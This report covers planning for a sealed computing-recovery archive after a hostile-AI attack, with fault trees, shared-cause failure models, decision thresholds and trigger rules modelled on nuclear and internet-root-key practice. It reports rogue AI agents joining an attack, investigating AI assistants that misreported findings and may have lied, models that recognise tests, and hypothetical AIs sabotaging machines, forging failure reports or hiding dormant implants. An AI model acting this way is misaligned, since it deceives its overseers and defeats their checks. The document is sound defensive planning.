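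METR also found that its AI assistants were unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of logs. A third described a malicious code change without making clear that it was malicious. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, says in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. The investigators had used GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had joined the attack, and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

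A suspect AI is useful for finding problems but cannot show that something is clean. If it reports that two files differ at a certain byte, anyone can look at that byte, but nobody can check its claim that a million lines of source contain no backdoor without repeating the work. Even when its findings can be checked, it could waste a team's time with trivial ones while leaving out the important one.

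Formal proofs can reduce the need for trust. An AI writes a detailed proof that a program meets its specification, and a much smaller program, the proof checker, verifies each step. Shapira's *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027* links to Google DeepMind's announcement that it had formally verified the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. It also links to a report of a bug in Lean, a widely used proof checker, that allowed a proof of a false statement. People would still have to trust the checker, the specification, and the computer that ran the check, so two checkers with separate code would be safer than one.

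A team that wants to rely on an AI's judgement needs a model that the adversary could not have changed. Planners could store one offline and print its hash. A matching hash would show that the model was the one they had stored, but not that it was honest or competent. Running a large model also takes many powerful chips, which the team might have no way to check.

Planners could test the model beforehand on planted alterations. But good results might not predict what it would do in a real emergency, because a model may recognise a test. AISI reported in October that when it replayed its July scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. This makes their good behaviour harder to interpret, though it does not show that they behaved well because they had noticed the test. Similarly, if a model found every planted alteration in rehearsal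 but reported none after an attack, planners could not be sure that there were none.

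## Which signs, in which combination, justify opening an archive?

A recovery team will rarely know that surviving systems cannot rebuild known-good computing. Some of its tests will have failed, others will be unfinished, and the adversary may have faked some results. The team will have to decide whether to open the archive while people go without computers. It needs to estimate the probability that rebuilding is impossible and decide how high that probability must be to justify opening the archive. Nobody appears to have worked this out for a recovery archive, but reactor engineers, doctors and data-storage researchers have solved similar problems.

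### A tree of requirements and paths

Rebuilding needs a machine, a toolchain, source code and a way to authenticate files. One working path to each is enough. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

rebuilding is possible = machine ∧ toolchain ∧ source ∧ authentication
machine = path 1 ∨ path 2 ∨ path 3 …

The other three requirements have paths of their own in the same way. Rebuilding is therefore impossible when at least one requirement has lost every path. The indicators fit on a tree:

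```
Survivors cannot rebuild known-good computing
if ANY of these is true:
│
├── NO MACHINE: every listed type is lost.
│   A type is lost if no machine of that type has stayed
│   out of the adversary's reach, and EITHER
│   ├── no test can tell clean machines from infected ones
│   └── OR a test works, but restored machines still fail it
│
├── NO TOOLCHAIN: BOTH of these are true
│   ├── no two independent toolchains match in
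│   │   diverse double-compiling
│   └── AND no auditable seed leads to a working compiler
│
├── NO SOURCE: for a necessary program and all substitutes,
│   └── no surviving copy of the source matches a
│       reliable record
│
└── NO AUTHENTICATION: for a necessary item and all substitutes,
    └── no reliable hash or public key survives from
        before the attack
```

The entry for source code is new because none of the five indicators proposed so far covers source code. The indicator based on rebuilt packages has no branch of its own because each rebuild uses a machine, a toolchain and source code together. A mismatch shows that the combination failed but not which part was at fault, so the team has to change one part at a time before it can cross out a path.

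A path counts as open only if it works together with open paths on the other branches.

Spare paths on one branch cannot make up for having no paths on another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about safeguards on AI systems. Some safeguards can compensate for one another, but the failure of a critical one can allow harm that improving the others cannot prevent.

The number of open paths also depends on what people want to rebuild. In *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery*, a review of how factories recover from ransomware, Chiu (2026) notes that a plant may rebuild its servers and still be unable to schedule work or authenticate its operators. Chiu proposes aiming first for the smallest safe and trusted production that the plant can resume. A comparable goal for a recovery team might be one trustworthy computer that can check hashes and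 compile programs. A simple board could be enough for that, though not for running a bank. A team that sets its first goal too high may declare rebuilding impossible when it is only slow.

### Why one sign is rarely enough

Several alarming discoveries would leave other paths open:

| Sign | Paths that may still be open |
|---|---|
| A compiler fails diverse double-compiling | Another pair of compilers, or a compiler built from an audited seed |
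| Thousands of packages stop reproducing | The same packages, built with other tools on other machines |
| One brand's computers all have firmware implants | Other types of machine, or computers in storage since before the attack |
| Public code sites are offline or altered | Copies on old discs or in developers' backups |
| Thieves have enough root keys to sign updates | Hashes on paper |

A single sign is decisive only if it rules out the last remaining way to rebuild. Suppose a team has ruled out every type of machine except one, and then finds an implant that defeats the only test for that type. If no machine of that type can be trusted on the basis of its history, the finding shows that rebuilding is impossible. The same finding would have meant much less on the first day of the emergency, when other types of machine might still have been usable.

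An untested path could turn out to be open or lost, so the team cannot conclude that rebuilding is impossible while every branch still has one. But testing them all could take months, and the team may have good reason to open the archive sooner, so it needs to estimate the probability that rebuilding is impossible.

### Three paths and a shared cause

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose each requirement has three paths, and each path has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others. A requirement fails only if all three paths do, which has a chance of 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance that at least one of the four requirements fails is

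1 − (1 − 0.008)⁴ ≈ 3%

Now suppose each requirement also has its own 5% chance of a shared cause, something that defeats all its paths at once. For machines this might be a flaw in firmware code that several makers use, and for toolchains an altered `strip` on every build machine. The chance that a requirement fails becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 5.76%

and the chance that rebuilding is impossible rises to

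1 − (1 − 0.0576)⁴ ≈ 21%

Adding more paths hardly helps, because the shared cause defeats those too:

| Paths for each requirement | Chance of a shared cause | Chance that rebuilding is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 3.2% |
| Three | 5% | 21.1% |
| Ten | 5% | 18.5% |
| Three | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Two | None | 15.1% |

Two paths with nothing in common are better than ten that share a 5% risk, so planners should focus on making a few paths truly different. A hostile AI could make the shared risk much larger than 5%. If that risk were 30% for each requirement, the chance that rebuilding is impossible would be about 77%.

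Shared causes also make the failure of one path evidence that others will fail. If two of the three paths to a toolchain have failed and the paths are independent, the third still has only a 20% chance of failing. With the 5% shared cause, that chance is about 65%, because two failures suggest that the shared cause is present. The team should next try the path that has least in common with the two that failed. If it works, the requirement is met. If it fails, the result is more informative than the failure of a similar path would be.

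Nuclear engineers have long made calculations like these for backup pumps and generators. A risk-assessment handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a simple method called the beta factor model. It divides each part's chance of failure, Q, into an independent share, (1 − β)Q, and a shared one, βQ, which disables every part at once. If a system needs only one of three parts, then

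chance of system failure = ((1 − β)Q)³ + βQ

When Q is small, the second term soon dominates. The NRC suggests this model for cases with little information about shared failures, and recovery archives are such a case. Reactor engineers can estimate β from operating records, but nobody has comparable records of toolchains or computer fleets after a severe attack. A planner should therefore try a range of values for β and see whether the decision changes.

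The handbook also warns against assuming that different equipment fails independently. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, electric and steam-driven pumps shared a minor part, the packing that seals the shaft, and it failed on both kinds. The handbook says that design, manufacturer, environment, service conditions and maintenance can all link failures, and that equipment from different manufacturers may still have the same design. For computers, planners could add shared source code, suppliers and network access.

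### How likely is likely enough?

Opening an archive on a false alarm uses up protection that people may need later. IRMI's *cyber security event recovery plans* also warns that recovery work can alert an adversary or destroy evidence. If an archive is needed but stays closed, the damage probably grows every week.

Let *p* be the chance that survivors cannot rebuild, F the cost of a false opening and M the cost of a missed one. Then

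expected cost of opening = (1 − *p*) × F
expected cost of leaving the archive sealed = *p* × M

Opening is worthwhile when the first of these is smaller than the second, which means

*p* > F / (F + M)

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer and write it as 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating someone who does not.

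Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so planners do not have to put a price on a lost archive. They can ask how many false openings they would accept to avoid one missed opening. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a doctor who treats at a 5% chance of disease is judging a missed case to be 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. The table applies this to the two results above, 3% and 21%:

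| Cost of a missed opening, compared with a false one | Open if *p* is above | At 3% | At 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 80% | Keep sealed | Keep sealed |
| The same | 50% | Keep sealed | Keep sealed |
| 4 times | 20% | Keep sealed | Open |
| 19 times | 5% | Keep sealed | Open |
| 99 times | 1% | Open | Open |

In two of the five rows, the decision depends on whether planners allowed for a shared cause. People who think failing to open the archive when it is needed would be far worse than opening it unnecessarily should open it long before they are sure that rebuilding is impossible.

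One easy mistake with the formula is to use the chance that systems are compromised as *p*. A team could be 99% sure that an attack had reached every laptop in a country and still think it very likely that someone could rebuild from stored machines.

Another mistake is to count the same harm twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues give the example of patients who have had a blood clot and may have another. If a doctor defines the disease as a new clot and also counts the new clot as the harm that treatment prevents, the clot is counted in both the probability of disease and the harm from leaving it untreated. Planners would make the same mistake if they called rebuilding "impossible" whenever the delay would do too much damage. They should call it impossible only if it can't be done by a set deadline with a listed set of resources, and count the damage from delay only in M.

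M should also be limited to the loss that opening the archive would prevent. If aging hardware or possible capture by the adversary leaves the archive with a one in four chance of working, a missed opening that seemed 19 times as bad as a false one is less than 5 times as bad, and the threshold rises from 5% to about 17%.

### Gruetzemacher's rule of proportion

Gruetzemacher proposed a similar rule in May 2026 for containing AI systems that have escaped human control. The threshold for using each of three classes of containment should be "roughly proportional" to the damage that the containment would itself cause. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 restricts critical infrastructure, for example by cutting networks, and class 2 shuts down essential systems such as electricity.

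The opening threshold is roughly proportional to the loss from a false opening (F) when F is much smaller than the loss from a missed one (M). If M is 99 times F, the threshold is 1%, and doubling F raises it to about 2%. This proportionality fails when F and M are similar. If they are equal, doubling F raises the threshold only from 50% to 67%.

The two thresholds measure different things, however. Gruetzemacher compares the damage from an incident with the damage from the response, which helps leaders decide how bad an incident must be before they act, but not how sure they must be that it is real. The framework requires "extremely high-confidence verification" for class 2 measures, but does not quantify this and leaves methods of detection and verification largely out of scope. Anyone applying it to an archive would have to get the evidence from indicators like the ones on the tree.

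Gruetzemacher also distinguishes automatic circuit-breakers from deliberate escalation. Circuit-breakers suit measures that people can quickly reverse, such as a halt in stock exchange trading. Escalation suits an active adversary and requires somebody to authorise each step. Opening an archive belongs with the deliberate measures because its secrecy, once lost, cannot be restored. An automatic rule could convene the decision-makers, but people should decide whether to open the archive.

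### Opening one part

A recovery team could keep the archive sealed, open a small part, or open all of it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes a similar choice for a doctor who can order another test. The doctor does nothing below a lower threshold, tests first between that and an upper threshold, and treats at once above the upper one.

Suppose opening a small part costs C and reveals for certain whether survivors can rebuild. For example, the team might take out one simple board and use it to check surviving machines. This is better than keeping everything sealed if *p* is above C/M, and better than opening everything if *p* is below 1 − C/F. With invented costs of 2 for the partial opening, 25 for a false full opening and 100 for a missed opening, the team should:

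- keep the archive sealed if *p* is below 2%
- open the small part if *p* is between 2% and 92%
- open everything at once if *p* is above 92%

Without the partial option, the team would have to open everything at 20%. A real test would give some wrong results, so the middle range would be narrower, but a partial opening that takes few resources could still be the best choice over most of the range.

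The team can use the tree to choose which part of the archive to open. A printed page of hashes may be enough if the authentication branch is empty, and the archived source code may be enough if the source branch is empty. The team should generally leave the hardware until last, because it can't be copied the way software on a write-protected disk can.

People have already opened one archive in stages. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, stores spare copies of seeds from the world's genebanks. During the Syrian war, the research centre ICARDA could no longer run its genebank in Aleppo. The 141,000 samples there were still in safe storage, but ICARDA could not grow fresh seed from them or send them to plant breeders. It became the first organisation to ask for seeds back from the vault.

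ICARDA made three withdrawals from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault. The vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* (2017) reports 38,073 samples in the first, in September 2015, and 54,354 in the second, in 2017. Staff sowed the first batch in November 2015, harvested new seed in 2016, and had returned more than 20,000 fresh samples to the vault by October 2017. By the last withdrawal, in August 2019, ICARDA had deposited 42,729 new samples, according to the vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019).

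ICARDA turned to the seed vault because it could not use its seeds in Aleppo, even though they had survived. A computing archive could be needed for a similar reason if millions of computers still worked but nobody could trust any of them. Opening the vault in stages let ICARDA refill it while part of it was still sealed. A computing archive would be harder to refill, because people would first need a trustworthy way to make new hardware. It could also face an adversary trying to infect its contents, which the seed vault did not.

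### A second archive

A duplicate archive reduces F, the harm from a false opening, because the other archive stays unopened. If F falls from a quarter of M to a twentieth, the opening threshold falls from 20% to about 5%, which justifies opening one of the two archives earlier.

This works only if the second archive remains useful after the adversary has seen the first. If the two are identical, an adversary that learns the contents of one can prepare for the other. The second archive should preferably contain different machines and compilers, and people should not take both to the same site.

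*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* shows how much independence matters for ordinary data loss. In its model, each extra copy multiplies the average time before all copies are lost by

α × (average time before a copy fails) / (average time to repair it)

Here α is 1 if the copies fail independently, and smaller if one failure makes another more likely. For the disks in the paper's example, each extra independent copy multiplies the time by about 4 million. At the lowest value of α given as reasonable in the paper, each copy multiplies it by only about 10. These figures don't apply to sealed archives, because the paper is about disks that people can repair in 20 minutes, but archive copies can also fail together. If every copy is encrypted with one key, losing that key makes them all useless.

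Inspection can also damage several copies in the same way, because, as the paper warns, people make mistakes when they handle offline storage, and reading it can wear it out. But an archive that nobody inspects may have failed unnoticed. Staff could reduce both risks by checking the archives at different times, with different equipment.

### Early or late?

The case for opening an archive early is that society may not be able to wait. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days, even within one region, could cause severe shortages or a complete collapse of supply chains. Rebuilding also takes time after the archive is open, so if people wait until every attempt to rebuild from surviving systems has failed, they may run short of power, spare parts or skilled staff before they can use what is inside.

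The argument for opening an archive late is that an active adversary can reach whatever people take out of it. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested this on a small scale by attacking AI agents' stored files and then restoring them. Recovery copies in protected storage restored the files exactly after all eight attacks. Copies that the compromised agent could reach worked after ordinary corruption, but not after an attack that also destroyed the backups.

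Official advice on removing intruders also puts isolation first. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* requires agencies to disconnect their networks from the internet, remove the known implants, rebuild their systems, verify the work and then reconnect, in that order. In separate advice to leaders, CISA estimated that networks would have to stay disconnected for several days. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that people must neutralise a hostile AI before they relax containment, or they will return to the situation they started in.

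A simple calculation can compare opening the archive now with waiting. Suppose survivors cannot rebuild, there is only one archive, and opening it now has a 50% chance of producing clean computers that stay clean. Suppose also that isolating the adversary first would raise that chance to 90%. Waiting is then worthwhile if the harm from the delay is less than 40% of what a successful opening would save. If each week of delay does 5% harm, the team can wait for up to eight weeks. These figures are also invented, but waiting makes sense only while the adversary's reach is shrinking and the archive is becoming safer to open.

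Waiting until the adversary has gone could also mean waiting forever, since no search can prove that nothing is there. A team could more realistically open part of the archive in one building with no network connection, use it to check machines and build software, and leave the wider network alone until later. The team would still have to control everything that entered the building, including chip programmers, disks and phones. Isolating the site would let the team start work early without connecting the archived computers to anything the adversary might control, though it would not protect the archive from a dishonest member of staff.

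## How can the conditions be written down in advance?

A team in the middle of a disaster is in a poor position to decide what would show that rebuilding is impossible. Anyone who dislikes a test result can find a reason to discount it. People can avoid much of this problem by writing trigger conditions before the event. Operators of US nuclear plants and the keepers of the internet's root key already use such rules.

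### Fifteen minutes to declare an emergency

US regulations require nuclear plants to sort emergencies into four classes: Notification of Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. Each class triggers planned actions, such as measures to protect the public in a General Emergency. A plant enters a class when it reaches an emergency action level, which the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012) defines as a "pre-determined, site-specific, observable threshold". One threshold is a radioactive release of more than twice the permitted limit for 60 minutes.

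Once operators have the readings, they have 15 minutes to declare the emergency. The NRC gives them another 15 to notify the state and county, and up to an hour to notify the NRC itself. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, warns that the first 15 minutes are not a "grace period" for fixing the fault to avoid a declaration.

Much of the guidance deals with doubtful readings. Operators have to confirm a reading, for instance by checking a related instrument. Thresholds must lie within the range the instrument measures accurately, because an off-scale reading can look like a broken instrument. An unexpected drop in the water above used fuel counts only if radiation nearby also rises. If a release is under way and nobody knows when it began, operators assume it has lasted long enough to count.

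Losing instruments can also trigger an emergency declaration at a nuclear plant. If control room operators at a running plant cannot determine the reactor's power, or any one of several other quantities, for 15 minutes, the plant declares an Unusual Event. If this happens during a major disturbance, the plant declares an Alert.

Reactors have three barriers against the release of radioactive material. Losing two is enough for a General Emergency if the third is under threat, so officials have time to act before the last one fails. An archive's threshold could similarly trigger a meeting of its decision-makers while one recovery path is still open, but it would not open the archive automatically.

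### When the internet's root key is lost

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Many of its answers carry signatures, which servers called validating resolvers check by tracing each one back to a single root key. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, manages this key through its affiliate IANA.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) lists the events that count as losing control of the root zone's key signing key (KSK). The key is compromised if somebody steals the equipment or breaks the signature algorithm. It is lost if IANA can no longer use it, for example because every device that holds it has failed. A security team assesses each incident, and a committee decides which of three written procedures to follow.

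IANA would discover a lost key no later than the next ceremony that needed it, when the system would still have at least 33 days of signatures in reserve. IANA must publish a replacement within 48 hours and then give resolver operators at least 30 days to install it, which takes 32 of the 33 days.

Using the signing key requires three of seven "crypto officers", volunteers from outside ICANN who hold the keys to safe deposit boxes. Restoring it from an encrypted backup requires five of seven other volunteers, the recovery key share holders. IANA's practice statement, *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (2025), assumes that 5% of trusted people are dishonest and sets the numbers so that the chance of a dishonest group forming is less than one in a million. The volunteers provide only some of this protection, because staff must also take part.

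A higher quorum protects against dishonesty but makes it harder to gather enough people after a disaster. The table assumes that each person's honesty and ability to travel are independent of the others':

| People needed, out of seven | Chance that enough are dishonest, if each has a 5% chance | Chance that enough can attend, if each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.4% | 77% |
| Five | 0.0006% | 23% |

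IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) therefore has separate steps for each combination of missing people, sites and backups. If the crypto officers cannot come in time, staff can drill open the deposit boxes while filming the work. If the share holders cannot come, staff create a temporary new key.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) also requires staff to treat a new key as compromised if they lose track of it, even briefly, while moving it between sites. This applies even without signs of tampering. An archive's planners could apply the same rule to their instruments and printed references.

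The rules are much clearer about loss than about compromise. Staff can test whether a key still works, but the plan includes no test that would reveal a secret copy, and the committee must judge whether a key has been compromised. A recovery team would have the same difficulty with computers that work normally but may be subverted.

### Signs that people explain away

Intelligence services keep lists of signs that an enemy is preparing to attack, such as troop movements and the call-up of reserves. These lists can fail even when analysts see the signs. In early October 1973, Israeli military intelligence knew that Egyptian and Syrian forces were massing near the front lines, but it believed that Egypt would not go to war without better aircraft and missiles. It largely took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

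A recovery team could similarly blame every failed rebuild on a bad disk. The nuclear rules limit this kind of excuse by letting operators disregard an alarming reading caused by planned work only if the work is going as planned. For an archive, a harmless explanation should count only after someone has removed the supposed cause and the test has passed. If engineers blame a disk, they should replace it and rerun the test.

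The conditions should also constrain pessimists. If a path to rebuilding passes the written test, it should count as open unless somebody can point to a specific fault in the test.

### The parts of a usable condition

The condition for opening an archive has to suit what the archive contains. Software Heritage keeps a large collection of source code online, so nobody has to decide when to open it. GitHub's Arctic Code Vault, in a former mine in Svalbard, holds a 2020 copy of public code on film. That copy could help if every online copy had been altered, but not if there were no trustworthy machines left.

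For an archive that holds both software and hardware, each condition should settle eight things:

| Part | What to write down | A version too vague to use |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The exact result to check, such as one compiler's hash | "The tools seem unreliable" |
| Instrument | The device that does the checking, and where it is kept | "A trusted computer" |
| Reference | The printed hash, and when somebody recorded it | "The correct version" |
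| Sample | Which machines or programs to test, and how to choose them | "A representative selection" |
| Teams | How many, and what they must not share | "A second opinion" |
| Deadline | A number of days from a stated event | "As soon as possible" |
| Failure | The result that closes a path | "Repeated problems" |
| Missing result | What happens if nobody can run the test | Nothing, because planners forgot it |

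The rule for lost control-room readings suggests that when nobody can run a test, planners should leave the path marked as untested but make the missing result a reason to meet. Counting the test as a failure would let an adversary close a path by destroying a cable. Ignoring it would be just as bad, because the team could then wait forever.

### Two sample conditions

Both of these conditions are illustrations, and their numbers are invented. They combine the indicators for toolchains and hardware with the rules above.

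For example, the test for loss of toolchains could be whether survivors can supply one named version of a C compiler. There are four paths, all of which worked in the last drill: find an intact copy, rebuild it with an old compiler, rebuild it with a second, unrelated compiler, or build it up from a hand-checked seed. Builds run on two types of surviving machine with no network connection, and a simple board from a sealed offline kit computes the hashes. Two teams, with separate machines, kits and copies of the source, try all four paths within 30 days of the order to start, and each writes down its results before they meet in person. The compiler's hash must match one printed at least two years before anyone noticed the attack. Each compiler that matches must then build 40 programs named in a sealed envelope, which also contains their hashes. The first path fails if neither team finds a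 matching copy in any listed place. Any path fails if both teams complete it and get a wrong hash, for the compiler or for any of the 40 programs, on both types of machine. If someone suggests a harmless cause, the teams remove it and repeat the test. A path that nobody can complete counts as untested. If all four paths fail, toolchains count as lost, and the decision-makers meet within 24 hours. They also meet if only one path still works, or if none has worked by the deadline and some are untested.

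A surviving copy that matches the old hash is known-good even if nobody can rebuild it, so the list starts with the cheapest path.

For example, a test for loss of hardware could measure whether any machine of three listed types, with different processors and unrelated firmware, has or can be given known-good firmware. Two teams, separated in the same way as for toolchains, have 60 days from the order to start. They test every listed machine in sealed storage, then each team tests 30 more of each type, chosen with dice from a printed list. Each team uses chip programmers from two makers, taken from an offline kit, and reads a test chip with known contents before and after each session. The teams read every chip that stores code in each machine and compare the unchanging part of its firmware with printed hashes. If any chips differ, the teams rewrite them, run the machine for a day and read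 them again. A type fails if no machine passes while the test chip still reads correctly. It also fails if both teams confirm, by another method, that a machine which passed has an implant, no other test works, and no machine from storage is left. A type that nobody can test is recorded as untested. If all three types fail, hardware counts as lost, and the decision-makers meet within 24 hours. They also meet if only one type passes, or if none has passed by the deadline and some are untested.

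If all 60 randomly chosen machines of one type fail, the teams can be 95% confident that the procedure works on less than about 5% of the machines of that type on the list. It might still work on some of them, so meeting the condition is only a reason to estimate the chance that rebuilding is impossible and compare it with the opening threshold.

### Trying them on four cases

| Case | Toolchain condition | Hardware condition |
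|---|---|---|
| Real failure: implants in sealed controllers, on every type of machine, alter programs and reinfect other chips | Met, because every build gives a wrong hash | Met, because rewritten chips do not stay clean |
| Benign failure: some disks have decayed, and a routine update has changed the firmware | Not met, because unfinished builds count as untested until the teams replace the disks | Not met, because the machines pass once the teams restore the older firmware |
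| Deception to get the archive opened: an AI sabotages networked machines and sends false reports of failure | Not met if one path works offline | Not met if the teams find or restore one clean machine |
| Deception to keep it sealed: an AI hides dormant implants where the tests do not look | Probably not met, which is the wrong result | Probably not met, which is the wrong result |

In the first case, the compilers may be intact. An old disc might hold a perfect copy, but the infected machines would still corrupt the 40 programs built with it. If the decision-makers saw only the toolchain result, they might take a clean compiler from the archive and run it on the same machines. The teams should therefore run both tests at the same time, and the decision-makers should read the results together.

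The last case is the most serious weakness. The sealed envelope helps if an implant alters many of the programs that a machine builds. If it alters a share *q* of them, 40 randomly chosen programs will all come out right with probability (1 − *q*)⁴⁰, which is about 1.5% if *q* is 10%, but 67% if *q* is 1%. A random choice would almost certainly miss an implant like Thompson's, which altered only the login program and new copies of the compiler. The envelope should therefore always include obvious targets, such as the login program and the kernel, and planners should fill the remaining places at random. Even then, an implant that did nothing until after the test would pass.

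### Rules that go out of date

Any condition that names particular compilers and chips will go out of date. The nuclear industry revises its guidance to deal with this problem, sometimes after an accident. After the Fukushima disaster, the NRC ordered plants to install reliable gauges for the water level in used-fuel pools, each with a backup. The Nuclear Energy Institute then added three thresholds based on these gauges to the guidance. An NRC notice refers to a later revision, dated September 2024.

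IANA reviews its root key documents every year. In April 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, it added a procedure for making signatures further in advance in case people could not reach the sites. The log entries for 2022 to 2025 record only new version numbers and dates, which could mean that nothing needed changing or that nobody checked carefully.

Schedules also slip. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives three years as the ideal interval between changes of the root key, but after the October 2018 change, the next came eight years later, on 11 October 2026. ICANN mentions pandemic restrictions and a move to new security hardware that required a new key. Four days after the switch, ICANN reported that the change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the Japanese domain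 registry.

Planners could copy the way IANA overlaps old and new keys. IANA published the new key 21 months before using it, and will not revoke the old one until January 2027. Planners could keep an old condition in force until its replacement has passed a drill. If the old condition expired on a fixed date and work on the replacement ran late, a disaster could happen while no condition was in force.

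### What to publish and what to keep secret

Published rules let outsiders find mistakes and judge whether decision-makers followed the rules, but adversaries can read them too. Nuclear emergency plans are public, so the Nuclear Energy Institute suggests that they refer to some security threats only by number and leave the descriptions to a confidential plan. IANA is more open, and its key management policy even gives the PIN for the smartcards, which is of little use without access to the cards and the equipment.

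An archive's planners could publish the form of each condition, the number of teams and the deadlines. They could keep secret the places where kits and machines are stored and the programs in the envelope. Secrecy creates a risk that an insider will swap the envelope, but planners can guard against this by publishing

H(list ∥ *r*)

The published hash is computed from the list joined to *r*, a long random number sealed in the envelope with the list. When the teams open the envelope, they recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. Without *r*, an adversary could try likely lists until one gave the right hash.

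An adversary that knows the thresholds could leave one path working so that the condition is not met, but people could then use that path to rebuild. The adversary benefits only if the path passes the test without actually working, so planners should put most of their effort into making the tests hard to fool.

### Drills

The root key is used regularly, so people would soon notice if it were lost. IANA also makes each share holder prove once a year that they still have their share. Nobody routinely uses a sealed archive in a way that would reveal a missing part or an unworkable instruction, so planners need to run drills.

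In some drills, an organiser should secretly install a harmless implant or break every path, because a team that has only seen tests pass may hesitate to report a loss. Other drills should include ordinary faults, such as a wrong clock or a decayed disk, to show how often the team mistakes them for an attack. The organiser can also send a forged failure report to see whether anyone acts on it before the teams meet in person.

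Planners can use the results of each drill to revise the rules. If the slowest path took 20 days in calm conditions, a 30-day deadline may be too short after a disaster. If a pair of compilers no longer gives the recorded result, planners should repair or replace that path while they still have clean machines. Each drill also uses up one envelope and exposes one kit, so planners should prepare several of both and keep the oldest kits sealed.
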